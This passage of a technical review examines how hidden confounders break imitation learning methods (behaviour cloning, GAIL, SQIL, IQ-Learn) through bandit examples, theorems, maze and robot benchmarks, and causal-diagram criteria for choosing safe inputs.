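Cloning learns the policy based on p_clone because that policy is the conditional distribution of actions given the history in the expert data. Vuorio and colleagues checked this with a recurrent network, which has a memory, and trained it on fresh expert data at every update to prevent overfitting. On recorded expert trajectories, the network quickly identified the best arm. When it chose the arms itself, it closely tracked the p_clone policy and did not converge to the expert's behaviour within the 100-step run.

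### What one failed pull does

With an expert error of 0.1, the expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong arm with probability 0.025. Under p_clone, pulling an arm therefore multiplies the odds that it is the correct one, relative to any other arm, by 0.9/0.025 = 36. With a feedback error of 0.3, negative feedback has a probability of 0.3 if the arm is correct and 0.7 if it isn't, so it multiplies those odds by 3/7. The table shows an imitator that starts with no preference, pulls one arm and gets negative feedback.

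| | Own pulls count as evidence (p_clone) | Own pulls are interventions (p_do) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the odds for the pulled arm | × 15.4 | × 3/7 |
| Belief that this arm is correct | 79% | 10% |
| Chance of pulling it again | 72% | 11% |
| Belief after a second failure on the same arm | 98% | 4% |

With p_clone, a failed pull makes the imitator more confident that it chose well. This inference is correct for the expert's recordings, where a failed pull was probably a good choice with unlucky feedback, but wrong for an imitator whose first pull was random.

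Ortega and colleagues used a less reliable expert, which chose the correct arm 60% of the time, and feedback that was right 75% of the time. Under p_clone, a failed pull then doubles the odds that the pulled arm is the correct one. They show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each policy. Two of the p_clone runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled it 19 times. All three p_do runs ended mostly on the correct arm.

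The p_do policy approaches the expert's behaviour in the long run, but Vuorio and colleagues point out that it may not do so as quickly as possible. Efficient exploration can require actions the expert never needed to demonstrate.

### Why the transition is sharp

Swamy and colleagues simulated the p_do and p_clone policies for 2,000 steps over a range of error rates. The p_do policy matched the expert everywhere except at a feedback error of exactly 0.5, where feedback carries no information. The p_clone policy matched the expert in some regions and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. Where it failed, it could indefinitely repeat its first random choice, which had a one-in-five chance of being right.

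A short calculation explains the boundaries. Suppose the imitator is almost certain of a wrong arm. Write p for the expert's probability of pulling the correct arm and q for its probability of pulling a particular wrong one. The imitator then pulls its favourite with probability p and the truly correct arm with probability q. Per step, the log-odds of the favourite against the correct arm change on average by

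(p − q) ln(p/q) − (p + q)(1 − 2ε_obs) ln((1 − ε_obs)/ε_obs).

The first term is the evidence the imitator reads into its own pulls, and the second is the evidence from feedback. For feedback errors below 0.5, the two are equal when p/q = (1 − ε_obs)/ε_obs, which is also when a failed pull leaves the odds unchanged. A wrong belief can sustain itself if a failed pull raises the odds, but it eventually fades if a failed pull lowers them. A small average change adds up over 2,000 steps, so a slight difference in an error rate can determine the outcome.

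With an expert error of 0.1, the boundary is a feedback error of 1/37, or 2.7%. With an expert error of 0.4, it is 1/7, or 14%. A less reliable expert is therefore safer to clone in this task, because its pulls reveal less about the context. Swamy and colleagues found the same trend in a simulation, but they added extra random pulls, so their boundaries may differ from these values. The simulation calculated both imitators' beliefs with Bayes' rule, so it did not test trained cloning or GAIL policies.

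### Asking the expert

One way to learn the p_do policy is to keep the expert available during training. The imitator acts, and at each step the expert, who knows the context, shows what it would have done. The imitator's own action goes into the history, and the loss compares its prediction with the expert's answer. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. Since the imitator's pulls don't depend on the context except through earlier feedback, the expert's answers at a history h have the distribution

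Σ p_do(c | h) π_E(a | c), summed over c.

Ordinary supervised learning on those answers therefore produces the right policy.

The procedure resembles DAgger but is used for a different reason. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. With a hidden context, cloning stays biased no matter how flexible the network is or how much data it has.

Recordings can't simply replace the expert's answers. If the recorded expert pulled arm 2 and the imitator pulls arm 4, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 4 doesn't help, since the expert probably pulled arm 4 there because it was correct. The problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence.

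Vuorio and colleagues prove, however, that demonstrations alone can be enough if every recording contains every state-action pair infinitely often. A long recording then shows how the environment responds in its particular context and, separately, how the expert acts there. A method can infer the context from the environment's responses and leave out how the expert acts. Plain cloning doesn't separate the two, so this requires an explicit inference model for the context. Swamy and colleagues' claim that interaction with the environment is necessary to prevent latching is too strong where this condition holds, though few real demonstrators try every action in every state in every run.

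### A bound on the long-run gap

GAIL doesn't ask the expert anything, but it does train on its own histories. Swamy and colleagues prove a theorem that covers it. They define the average imitation gap as the expert's average reward per step minus the imitator's, and bound it as runs become very long:

| Method | Error at step t | Bound on the long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | ε_off(t), mismatch with the expert's actions on the expert's histories | Σ ε_off(t), summed over all steps |
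| Reward matching, such as GAIL | ε_rew(t), largest difference in any candidate reward between the imitator's runs and the expert's | ε_rew(∞) |
| Querying the expert, such as DAgger | ε_on(t), mismatch with the expert's answers on the imitator's histories | H × ε_on(∞) |

Here ε(∞) is the upper limit of the error late in the run, and H bounds the expert's total cost of recovering from any one mistake. The sum for behaviour cloning also includes a term for how much remains unknown at each step given the history.

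The difference comes from how much early mistakes affect the average over a run. With GAIL and DAgger, errors in the first few steps add a fixed amount to the total, which becomes negligible when divided by the run length T. With cloning, a mistake can lead the imitator to a history absent from its training data and reduce its reward for the rest of the run, up to T steps. Dividing by T only cancels that factor, so the errors add up.

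The theorem has several conditions:

- The history must eventually reveal what matters about the context. Formally, for every candidate function of state, action and context, some function of history and action must come arbitrarily close to it on average, whichever policy produced the history.
- The candidates must include the true reward for reward matching, or the expert's true value function for querying.
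- To close the gap completely, some policy available to the imitator must drive the errors to zero, and training must find it. If training ends within ε of an equilibrium between policy and discriminator, the gap is at most ε for reward matching and Hε for querying.

The bandit meets the conditions if random errors ensure that every arm keeps being chosen. A candidate reward for choosing the arm with the best feedback so far then converges to the true reward.

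These conditions matter for GAIL in practice because both the policy and the discriminator need the history. Without it, the bandit has the same problem as the hidden coin example. The discriminator would be unable to distinguish a random imitator from the expert, even though the imitator earns a reward of 0.2 per step and the expert earns 0.9.

The result for cloning also has limitations. It is an upper bound, and Swamy and colleagues use a problem with no hidden context to show that the bound can be tight. In that problem, an imitator walks along a cliff and falls with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Its error shrinks towards zero, but it almost certainly falls eventually and earns nothing afterwards. This shows the harm done by irreversible mistakes rather than by latching, for which the bandit is better evidence. The theorem also does not limit how long recovery takes, so it guarantees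 little on a short task.

### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and DAgger on two simulated running tasks in which the expert had access to a randomly chosen target speed. In HalfCheetah, the imitator's input showed only whether it was running above or below the target. In Ant, the target was hidden from the imitator for the first 200 steps and then revealed. Each method started with 25 demonstrations and was tested in two versions. One used only the current state as input, and the other also used recent states and actions, covering five steps in total.

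Adding history sharply lowered cloning's reward on both tasks, but not DAgger's. On HalfCheetah, DAgger with history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it. In Ant, every method's error fell once the target appeared, and DAgger's fell the most.

The Ant task separates the two kinds of evidence particularly well. The target affects the reward but not the physics, so for the first 200 steps the only clue to it is how fast the expert is running. That speed is an excellent clue in the demonstrations, but the imitator can't infer the target from its own speed during its own run, because it chose that speed itself.

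Both methods had the same computing budget, but DAgger also received the expert's answers on new runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much interaction would help without those answers. The comparison did not include GAIL, and the closest evidence for it is its slower collapse in Tagor and colleagues' mazes, where the wind was the hidden variable.

### Where SQIL and IQ-Learn fall

The theorem doesn't cover SQIL or IQ-Learn. SQIL and the online version of IQ-Learn train on their own failures as well as on stored data. Given the full history, stored transitions from older versions of the imitator are accurate, because those versions didn't know the context either. The expert did know it, so its transitions cause the same mixed-buffer error as with the hidden coin.

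In the bandit with the same error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the expert repeats an arm 72% of the time after one failed pull. If SQIL's policy receives the full history but still acts at random, the average reward in an evenly mixed buffer is 0.66 for repeating the failed arm and 0.16 for each alternative. GAIL's ideal discriminator also ranks repeating the failed arm above the alternatives.

If the imitator repeats the failed arm, its true chance of positive feedback is 34%. GAIL trains on that rate because it counts future rewards over the imitator's own runs. In SQIL's buffer the rate is 58%, because most examples of repeating a failed arm come from an expert who knew the arm was correct. This overestimate makes SQIL more prone to latch early in a run.

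The data improve later in training. Long strings of failures on one arm are common for a latched imitator and very rare for the expert, so nearly all such histories in the buffer come from the imitator and have a reward of 0. SQIL can therefore learn to leave the arm after a long string of failures. These figures are calculated for the start of training and cannot be used to predict how a fully trained SQIL policy would behave.

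Offline IQ-Learn does not train on histories generated by its own policy. Where its objective reduces to that of behaviour cloning, it would learn the p_clone policy from the history and latch in the same way.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of offline methods that derive a policy from a value function, a class that includes IQ-Learn. Suppose the only assumption is that the expert's value function is among the method's candidates. If two actions have equal value, the value function doesn't show which one the expert prefers, so the method must split its choices between them. It then enters states that don't appear in the demonstrations. In a two-step example, the resulting loss is at least 1/4 even with unlimited data. The example has no hidden variable, so this failure can occur in addition to latching.

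The same paper cites a 2024 result that cloning has no inherent disadvantage against methods that query the expert, if the imitator can represent the expert's policy accurately. A hidden context violates that condition, because no imitator can act on the context before the history reveals it.

### Robot policies with memory

Recent robot experiments confirm that adding history can hurt, but they don't all support the same explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained cloned policies on an endless stream of simulated demonstrations, generated by scripts designed to move like human operators. Adding the previous 24 states lowered the training loss but could also lower the success rate. Overfitting can't be the cause, since the data never ran out. They suggest that the policy may copy its previous action, or that a larger input leaves more room for unfamiliar situations,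 but they don't settle the question. Each script followed a randomly drawn plan that the current state didn't show, so the plan may have acted as a hidden context.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on four real-world tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Policies given only the current images succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and policies given a plain history succeeded 12.8% of the time. In a task of moving handfuls of marshmallows, the policy with history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. Policies whose history contained only a few key moments, chosen by a vision-language model, succeeded 53.6% of the time.

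They attribute the failures to demonstrations covering only a tiny fraction of the histories a robot can produce. In a simulated task where the robot enters a password, they trained the network to report how many buttons it had already pressed. This made it more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but on its own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

This differs from the bandit because the expert has no extra information for the imitator to misinterpret. The robot needs to remember which drawers it has opened, and the history contains that information. More data should therefore help, and on a task that involved swapping mugs, the policy with a plain history caught up once it had enough demonstrations. In the bandit, more demonstrations of the same kind would make no difference.

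Memory can also help when the demonstrations include recoveries. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an adversary disturbed the scene while an operator tried to finish the task, for example by taking a packed item back out of its box. On long simulated packing tasks held out from training, giving the policy its last two seconds of actions raised success from 41.6% to 57.6%. With standard demonstrations, the gain was only about 4 percentage points. Recoveries show what to do after a setback and make past actions a less reliable guide to the next one, much as a higher expert error does in the bandit. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The training also added noise to the action history and sometimes removed it, which would discourage the policy from copying past actions.

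### Language models

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models face the same problem. A model learns to continue text by writers who knew things the text doesn't state. Each sentence it generates joins the history, and the model treats that sentence as if an informed writer had produced it. In their imagined example, a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos and the assistant agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again.

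In this account, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions. A sentence should therefore change what the model infers about the hidden information only if the user wrote it. If the model treats its own output as evidence and that output later enters its training data, retraining reinforces the mistake. Ortega and colleagues support this with theory and the invented dialogue, not with measurements on language models. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden information clear.

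Some current training methods use the model's own histories. In on-policy distillation, a smaller model generates text and a larger one supplies the training signal for it, which Viano and colleagues treat as a form of querying the expert. This resembles counterfactual teaching, but it corrects delusions about a hidden context only if the larger model is given information about that context that the smaller one lacks, so it can't correct them when both models receive the same text.

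## The four methods tested side by side

Most of the evidence so far comes from small worked examples or from experiments on one or two methods. Tagor and colleagues tested behaviour cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn on the same confounded maze tasks and presented the experiments at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. They ran two versions of each method. The adjusted version receives only inputs that a causal diagram marks as safe, and the plain version receives every observed variable, including a deliberately misleading sensor. This section covers the plain versions because engineers normally use the methods this way.

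### Two robots in disturbed mazes

The mazes come from OGBench, a public collection of simulated control tasks. Each comes in a medium and a large size. Tagor and colleagues added a hidden disturbance, took one variable away from the imitator and gave it a sensor instead:

| | Ant mazes | Humanoid mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Four legs, 8 controlled joints | Human-shaped, 21 controlled joints |
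| Time limit | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Hidden from everyone | Wind that pushes the robot | Ground tremors that push the robot |
| Visible only to the expert | Direction the body faces | Velocity of the centre of mass |
| Misleading sensor | Compass deflected by the wind | Vibration sensor affected by the tremors |
| Size of the imitator's observation | 35 numbers | 89 numbers |

In this report's terms, the body's direction is an expert-only variable, the wind is shared noise and the compass is a misleading sensor, so each maze combines all three problems.

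*CILBench* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim), an earlier draft of the benchmark that covers only the ant mazes, gives more detail on the compass. The compass reading combines the robot's true heading, the wind direction and some random noise. The wind holds one value for five steps and then changes. Nothing in the maze depends on the compass, so it has the same place in the causal diagram as the compass at the junction.

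The wind follows the same distribution in training as in the demonstrations, but a different one in the final test. An imitator may have learned, for instance, that the expert turns right when the needle points east. Following that rule in the final test makes it run into walls.

### Experts, seeds and test runs

Tagor and colleagues built each expert by cloning OGBench's demonstrations, then improving the resulting policy with reinforcement learning in the disturbed maze, in some cases with extra rewards for progress. The expert observes the robot's full state but not the wind or the tremors, so it often fails too.

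They used three random seeds for each task and tested most policies over 1,000 runs. On the large humanoid maze they could manage only 100 runs per imitator, and they trained plain SQIL there for 1 million steps instead of 2 million. They justified the shorter training by noting that every algorithm had reached its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) before 1 million steps on every task.

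The reported standard errors for the main success rates are about what chance alone would produce in 1,000 runs of one fixed policy. We can therefore infer little from them about how much retraining the policy would change the result, which matters for a method as unstable as GAIL.

### Success rates at full strength

These are the percentages of runs in which each policy reached the goal:

| Maze | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
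|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of the unadjusted imitators ever reached the goal in the ant mazes. The medium maze can be solved without observing the body's direction, because the adjusted versions didn't observe it and succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs.

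The humanoid results are harder to interpret. On the medium maze, SQIL's 0.1% comes from a single success that took 1,800 of the 2,000 steps. On the large maze, cloning's 5.0% is five successes in 100 runs, too few to distinguish it from the expert's 7.0%. An expert success rate that low also leaves little room to rank the imitators. A method that scored zero in 100 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%.

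The large humanoid maze also strongly affects any average. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Tagor and colleagues report that plain cloning reached 5.6% of the expert's success rate across the four tasks. They calculated this by dividing cloning's average success rate by the expert's average. Calculating the ratio for each maze and then averaging the ratios would give 22%, and most of that would come from those five successful runs.

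Methods with zero success can still behave differently. The return, or total reward, falls with every step before the robot reaches the goal, and it also depends on how far from the goal the robot ends up. On the large ant maze, GAIL averaged −398, so it probably got further than the other three plain methods, which scored between −468 and −484. The expert scored −255. On both humanoid mazes, however, GAIL had the lowest return of the four.

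### Why training scores gave no warning

The plain policies appeared to perform well during training. The March 2026 version gives the drop in return between training and the final test for GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. Adding each drop back to the final score gives the approximate training scores below, with the plain version first and the adjusted version second. Scores in each maze are scaled so that the worst method's final score is zero.

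| Maze | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn | Expert's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 225 / 228 | 325 / 336 | 332 / 330 | 271 |
| Ant, large | 175 / 185 | 225 / 300 | 251 / 290 | 229 |
| Humanoid, medium | 57 / 96 | 277 / 312 | 297 / 241 | 225 |
| Humanoid, large | 92 / 145 | 263 / 274 | 302 / 172 | 136 |

On the medium ant maze, the two versions of each method scored almost the same before the wind changed. Afterwards, plain SQIL fell from 325 to 5 and plain IQ-Learn from 332 to 3. On the humanoid mazes, plain IQ-Learn did better in training than the adjusted version. This makes sense because the vibration sensor is a useful clue as long as the tremors follow the same pattern as in the demonstrations.

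Tagor and colleagues conclude that testing under the training conditions can't reveal confounding. In the large ant maze, the two versions of SQIL score 75 points apart under those conditions, a wider gap than at the junction. But an engineer with only the plain version would see only its score of 225, which looks fine next to an expert's 229.

They attribute the drop at deployment to a shift that "affects only non-causal methods", meaning the plain versions, but in the same results the adjusted versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn also lost between 60 and 134 points. On the humanoid mazes, adjusted GAIL lost more than plain GAIL did. The misleading sensor can't have caused the adjusted versions' losses, because they never receive it. Perhaps the new disturbances make the mazes harder for every method, or perhaps the training scores come from unusually good checkpoints. Either would explain some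 of the plain versions' losses too, but not a fall of more than 300 points on the medium ant maze, where the adjusted versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn lost 60 and 73.

Choosing checkpoints by their training score could make the problem worse. If the compass helps during training, the best-scoring checkpoint may be the one that relies on it most. Tagor and colleagues didn't test this.

Engineers can also monitor the loss of GAIL's discriminator, but it would be a poor warning of confounding. In the *CILBench* experiments, plain GAIL's discriminator had a lower loss than the adjusted version's, and Tagor and colleagues took this as a sign that it relied on spurious features. But a discriminator with an extra input can usually separate the expert from the imitator more easily, whether or not that input is confounded.

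### Weakening the compass disturbance

A row of zeros can't show which method is most fragile. Tagor and colleagues therefore repeated the ant experiments with the compass disturbance at 15%, 50% and 85% of its full strength. The setting changes only how far the compass strays from the true heading, and the wind pushes the robot as before. These are the plain versions' success rates in percent:

| Maze and strength | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
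|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 15% | 47.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Medium, 50% | 30.6 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium, 85% | 0.0 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium, 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, 15% | 18.4 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 21.2 |
| Large, 50% | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, 85% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is the best evidence that the compass causes the failures, because for a given maze the robot and the inputs are the same in every row and only the quality of the compass changes. At 15% the compass still gives a mostly accurate heading, and plain GAIL even beat adjusted GAIL on the medium maze, by 80.5% to 76.6%.

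The sweep also helps address a possible flaw in the comparison between plain and adjusted versions. On the ant mazes, the adjusted versions receive up to ten past steps, while Tagor and colleagues describe the plain versions as receiving the full observation at each step. If that means only the current step, the plain versions had less history as well as an extra sensor. But the same inputs were enough for 80% success on the medium maze at 15% strength, so a lack of history can't explain the zeros on that maze. It might explain some of the gap on the large maze, where the best plain method reached 21.2% at 15% strength and the best adjusted one reached 51.8%. Tagor and colleagues attribute that gap to small compass errors that build up over a longer route.

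On the medium maze, cloning is the weakest method at 15% but outperforms SQIL and IQ-Learn at 50%. From 15% to 50%, cloning loses 17 percentage points, GAIL loses 40, and SQIL and IQ-Learn lose all of their roughly 80. Tagor and colleagues attribute cloning's weak result at 15% to its lack of practice, which leaves it unable to recover when a slightly wrong compass causes compounding errors.

### Why SQIL and IQ-Learn might fail first

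Tagor and colleagues attribute the order in which the methods collapse to how strongly each one relies on the distribution of expert actions given the observed variables. Behaviour cloning only fits this distribution, SQIL and IQ-Learn also amplify it through bootstrapping, and GAIL relies on it least directly. They add that GAIL's larger budget for practice in the environment may also have helped.

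The ranking rests on few results. Only one setting, the medium maze at 50%, separates cloning from SQIL and IQ-Learn. On the large maze, all three drop to zero together. SQIL and IQ-Learn may also be almost the same method here, since the IQ-Learn pseudocode reduces to nearly the same loss as SQIL's.

**Practice budget.** With a limit of 1,000 steps per run, cloning gets no practice, SQIL and IQ-Learn get 2 million steps and GAIL gets up to 10 million. If practice alone decided the order, cloning would collapse first, but at 50% strength it succeeds in 30.6% of runs while SQIL and IQ-Learn never succeed. Something else about those two methods must make them more fragile, and bootstrapping is a reasonable candidate.

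GAIL is both the only on-policy method and the one with the most practice, so either difference could explain its lead. SQIL and IQ-Learn reached their best checkpoints within 1 million steps, which suggests that more practice wouldn't have raised their training scores, but those scores don't measure robustness to the shift. A fairer test would stop GAIL after 100 of its 500 rounds, when it has used 2 million steps, the same number as SQIL and IQ-Learn.

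SQIL and IQ-Learn may have collapsed sooner than GAIL partly because they had learned to use the compass better, another explanation that Tagor and colleagues don't discuss. At full strength on the medium ant maze, both scored about 100 points more than GAIL during training. Comparing checkpoints with equal training scores would help to separate this effect from that of bootstrapping.

Tagor and colleagues also varied the time limit at full strength and trained each method again on demonstrations of matching length. With 500 or 1,000 steps, every plain method scored zero on both mazes. With 1,500 steps, GAIL reached 26.5% on the medium maze and behaviour cloning reached 0.5%, while SQIL and IQ-Learn stayed at zero. All four still scored zero on the large maze.

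Being on-policy can't by itself explain GAIL's rise, since GAIL was just as on-policy with the 1,000-step limit. The longer limit also gave the robot more time to recover from wrong turns and raised the maximum amount of practice GAIL could get by half. SQIL and IQ-Learn had the same extra time in each run but no extra practice, and they did not improve. That fits the budget explanation, although GAIL might be better at using the extra time. Running the GAIL policy trained with the 1,000-step limit for 1,500 steps would show how much the extra time alone helps.

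The theory of on-policy recovery also applies only loosely to the mazes, because the wind and the robot's direction both keep changing, and the theory doesn't cover a change in the wind's distribution after training.

On the medium humanoid maze the order is different, with cloning first, then IQ-Learn, SQIL and GAIL. GAIL's last place isn't evidence about confounding, because the adjusted version also scored zero on both humanoid mazes. GAIL had up to 4 million steps of practice with a much more complex robot, and it seems never to have learned the task. Cloning's lead over IQ-Learn and SQIL fits the idea that bootstrapping makes confounding worse. Tagor and colleagues think the plain methods did better here than on the ant mazes because tremors disturb the robot less than wind does, but this remains a guess because they didn't vary the sensor's disturbance on the humanoid mazes.

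Chance may explain some of GAIL's scores, which are irregular in ways that a steadily worsening compass wouldn't produce. On the medium maze, GAIL scores 40.0% at half strength, 38.4% at 85% and zero at full strength. On the large maze, its return is no better than cloning's at 85% strength but about 70 points better at 100%. With three seeds, an average of 26.5% could mean three equally mediocre policies, or one that succeeds about 80% of the time and two that never do. The evidence that SQIL and IQ-Learn are more fragile than cloning is therefore only suggestive, and the evidence that GAIL is especially robust is weaker.

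### The earlier CILBench results

The *CILBench* draft tested only cloning and GAIL. On the medium ant maze, both plain versions failed in all 1,000 test runs, while the expert succeeded 89% of the time. Maps of the robot's position show the plain imitators stuck near the start. Their returns were low on both mazes, again on a scale that sets the worst method to zero:

| Maze | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
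|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 0.0 | 29.6 | 264.7 |
| Ant, large | 1.9 | 0.0 | 56.4 |

These results agree with the later paper on the main point, but not on GAIL's advantage. In the draft, GAIL did no better than cloning on the large maze, while in the later paper it beat cloning by 72 points. The draft's version of GAIL collected 10 runs per round instead of 20, and its published training curve for the medium maze covers 300 rounds instead of 500, which would be at most 3 million steps of practice. The difference is consistent with GAIL's lead coming from practice, but Tagor and colleagues also changed several other training settings between the two versions.

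### A sensor designed to mislead

According to the draft, the benchmark's designers wanted hidden variables strong enough to make the plain methods visibly fail, while leaving the imitator enough other information to recover the expert's behaviour. The benchmark can therefore show that the failure is possible in long, complex tasks and let us compare methods once it occurs, but it doesn't measure how often real robots face such a sensor or how badly it affects them.

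Real sensors are also rarely as easy to discard as the compass, which affects nothing in the maze and which the robot doesn't need to find its way. A camera image, for example, may contain both a misleading background and the only view of the object the robot must pick up.

The experiments also lack a control that isolates the effect of the hidden common cause. A policy that relied on the compass would also fail if the compass went out of calibration between training and testing for a reason unrelated to the wind, even though no hidden variable would then affect both the sensor and the outcome. The strength sweep shows how much damage an unreliable compass does, but not how much worse the damage is when the force that deflects the needle also pushes the robot.

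### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the four-way comparison, although the code is public, or to have tested SQIL or IQ-Learn with a hidden confounder. The independent evidence covers behaviour cloning and, to a lesser extent, GAIL.

The closest test of GAIL comes from Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*. They trained GAIL and cloning on three simulated robots and added an input that was informative in training but not in the test. In one version, the input was the previous action, as in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, and random noise replaced it in the test. In the other, it was a flag that switched on when, for example, the robot exceeded a certain speed, and it stayed off throughout the test. GAIL's average returns over five training runs were:

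| Extra input | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
| Flag | 1,733 | 2,492 | 2,628 |
| Previous action | 579 | 1,367 | 2,052 |

GAIL lost between a third and five-sixths of its return, so it did not learn to ignore the extra input by practising in the environment. It kept some of its ability in every case, unlike in the mazes at full strength. However, the robot's recorded states and actions determined both inputs, so neither involved a hidden variable.

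The experiment can't show how GAIL ranks against cloning. Qi and colleagues used only four demonstrations, thinned out to 200 state-action pairs, and cloning scored close to zero or below even without the extra input, so its score had little room to fall when that input was added.

Shao and colleagues tested behaviour cloning with real hidden variables. They modified three simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper) so that each had to match a target speed that kept changing during the run. The expert saw the target, but the dataset omitted it. They also added noise that affected both the states and the actions, to imitate wind. Cloning failed to learn a meaningful policy on any of the three robots, with or without access to the history.

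This failure occurred without a sensor designed to mislead. The reference score was also fair, because it came from the expert acting under the same noise, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains. The comparison included two versions of cloning and two methods designed for hidden variables, but not GAIL, SQIL or IQ-Learn. The running experiments by Swamy and colleagues, in which history made cloning worse, also left out those three methods. So outside the mazes, several groups have found that cloning fails under confounding, but the evidence on how fragile the other three methods are by comparison comes from one team.

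## Choosing the inputs from a causal diagram

In the same mazes, Tagor and colleagues trained a second version of each method without the misleading sensor as an input. They chose the inputs with a test on the causal diagram, based on one that Zhang and colleagues devised for single decisions. An engineer can run the test without measuring the hidden variables or knowing the reward, but has to know which variables influence which.

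### The π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the demonstrations determine a policy that produces exactly the expert's reward distribution in every model that fits the diagram. The definition covers all of these models because a diagram shows which variables influence which others, but not how.

The test concerns back-door paths, which connect the action to the outcome and begin with an arrow into the action. In the demonstrations, these paths can make the action and the outcome correlate for reasons other than the action's effects. Including a variable on the path as an input blocks the path, unless the variable is a collider, such as the compass. A collider blocks the path as long as the inputs include neither it nor anything it influences.

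A set of inputs satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if the imitator observes every input in the set before acting and the set blocks every back-door path. An imitator that copies the expert's action probabilities given those inputs then matches the expert. The proof is the same as for an imitator that sees every parent of the action, because once the back-door paths are blocked, P(y | a, z) is the same whether the action is observed or set. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if no set of observed variables satisfies the criterion, no policy learned from the demonstrations will match the expert in every model that fits the diagram.

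At the junction, there are two back-door paths once the goal side is included:

turn ← goal side → success

turn ← facing → compass ← wind → success

| Inputs | Path through the goal side | Path through the compass | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Blocked | No |
| Goal side | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| Compass | Open | Open | No |
| Goal side and compass | Blocked | Open | No |

The hidden tail light on the motorway is a harder case because it affects both the driver's acceleration and how good that acceleration is. The drone doesn't record it, so nothing can block the path it creates between acceleration and outcome. In a version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always succeeds and the clone succeeds half the time. If the tail light affected only the driver's choice, the recorded speeds and positions would be enough for exact imitation. In general, a hidden variable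 that influences the expert is harmless if its only open route to the outcome is through the expert's action.

### Tests on motorway traffic and digit images

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a motorway example based on drone recordings. The imitator had to choose a car's speed. It could see the speed of the car in front and whether a car on the left was braking. The hidden tail light affected both the driver and the car on the left, while hidden weather affected the car on the left and the reward. The left car's braking was therefore a collider, like the compass, and only the front car's speed was a safe input.

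They trained one policy on the safe input and another on both inputs, then measured how far each policy's reward distribution was from the expert's. The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, was 0.0018 for the first policy and 0.2937 for the second.

Their other experiment has no safe set of inputs, but the data include an intermediate result between the action and the reward. The action determines whether an image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The image and a hidden variable, which also influences the expert's action, then determine the intermediate result, and this result determines the unrecorded reward. Since the action affects the reward only through the intermediate result, a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of results also reproduces the expert's rewards. Zhang and colleagues call such a result a surrogate.

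To find that policy, the imitator needs to know what result each action would cause. With x for the action, w for the image and s for the result, this is

P(s | do(x)) = Σ P(w | x) Σ P(s | x′, w) P(x′), summed over w and x′.

The formula works because the action's whole effect passes through the image, and the hidden variable doesn't influence the image directly. The resulting policy may differ greatly from the expert's. In a small example with the same hidden influence, the expert chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and succeeds in 82% of cases. Copying the expert's action frequencies gives a success rate of only 70.5%, whereas always choosing action 0 matches the expert's 82%.

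With the digit images, the surrogate method had an L1 distance of 0.0634, about a third of cloning's 0.1900. For a reward of 0 or 1, these distances correspond to gaps in success rate of about 3 and 10 percentage points. Both experiments used a diagram known to be correct, so they don't show how well the approach works when the diagram is wrong.

### Several decisions in a row

Checking each action separately isn't enough when there are several. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* gives an example with two hidden coins, U₁ and U₂, each 0 or 1. The expert's first action equals U₁. A recorded variable Z is 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise, and the expert's second action equals Z. The reward is 1 if an even number of the first action, the second action and U₂ are 1, which is always true for the expert. An imitator can set its second action equal to Z, but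 it has to guess the first, so its average reward is 0.5.

An older test, designed to predict the effects of a fixed sequence of actions, approves this diagram. It treats the second action as fixed in advance, but the imitator's second action will depend on Z. This opens a path:

first action ← U₁ → Z → second action → reward

The sequential π-backdoor criterion avoids this mistake by working backwards from the last action. It checks each action as if the imitator had already replaced the expert at every later step. In the diagram, this means deleting the arrows into the later actions and drawing new ones from the imitator's chosen inputs. The action passes if its inputs block every back-door path, or if it no longer affects the outcome.

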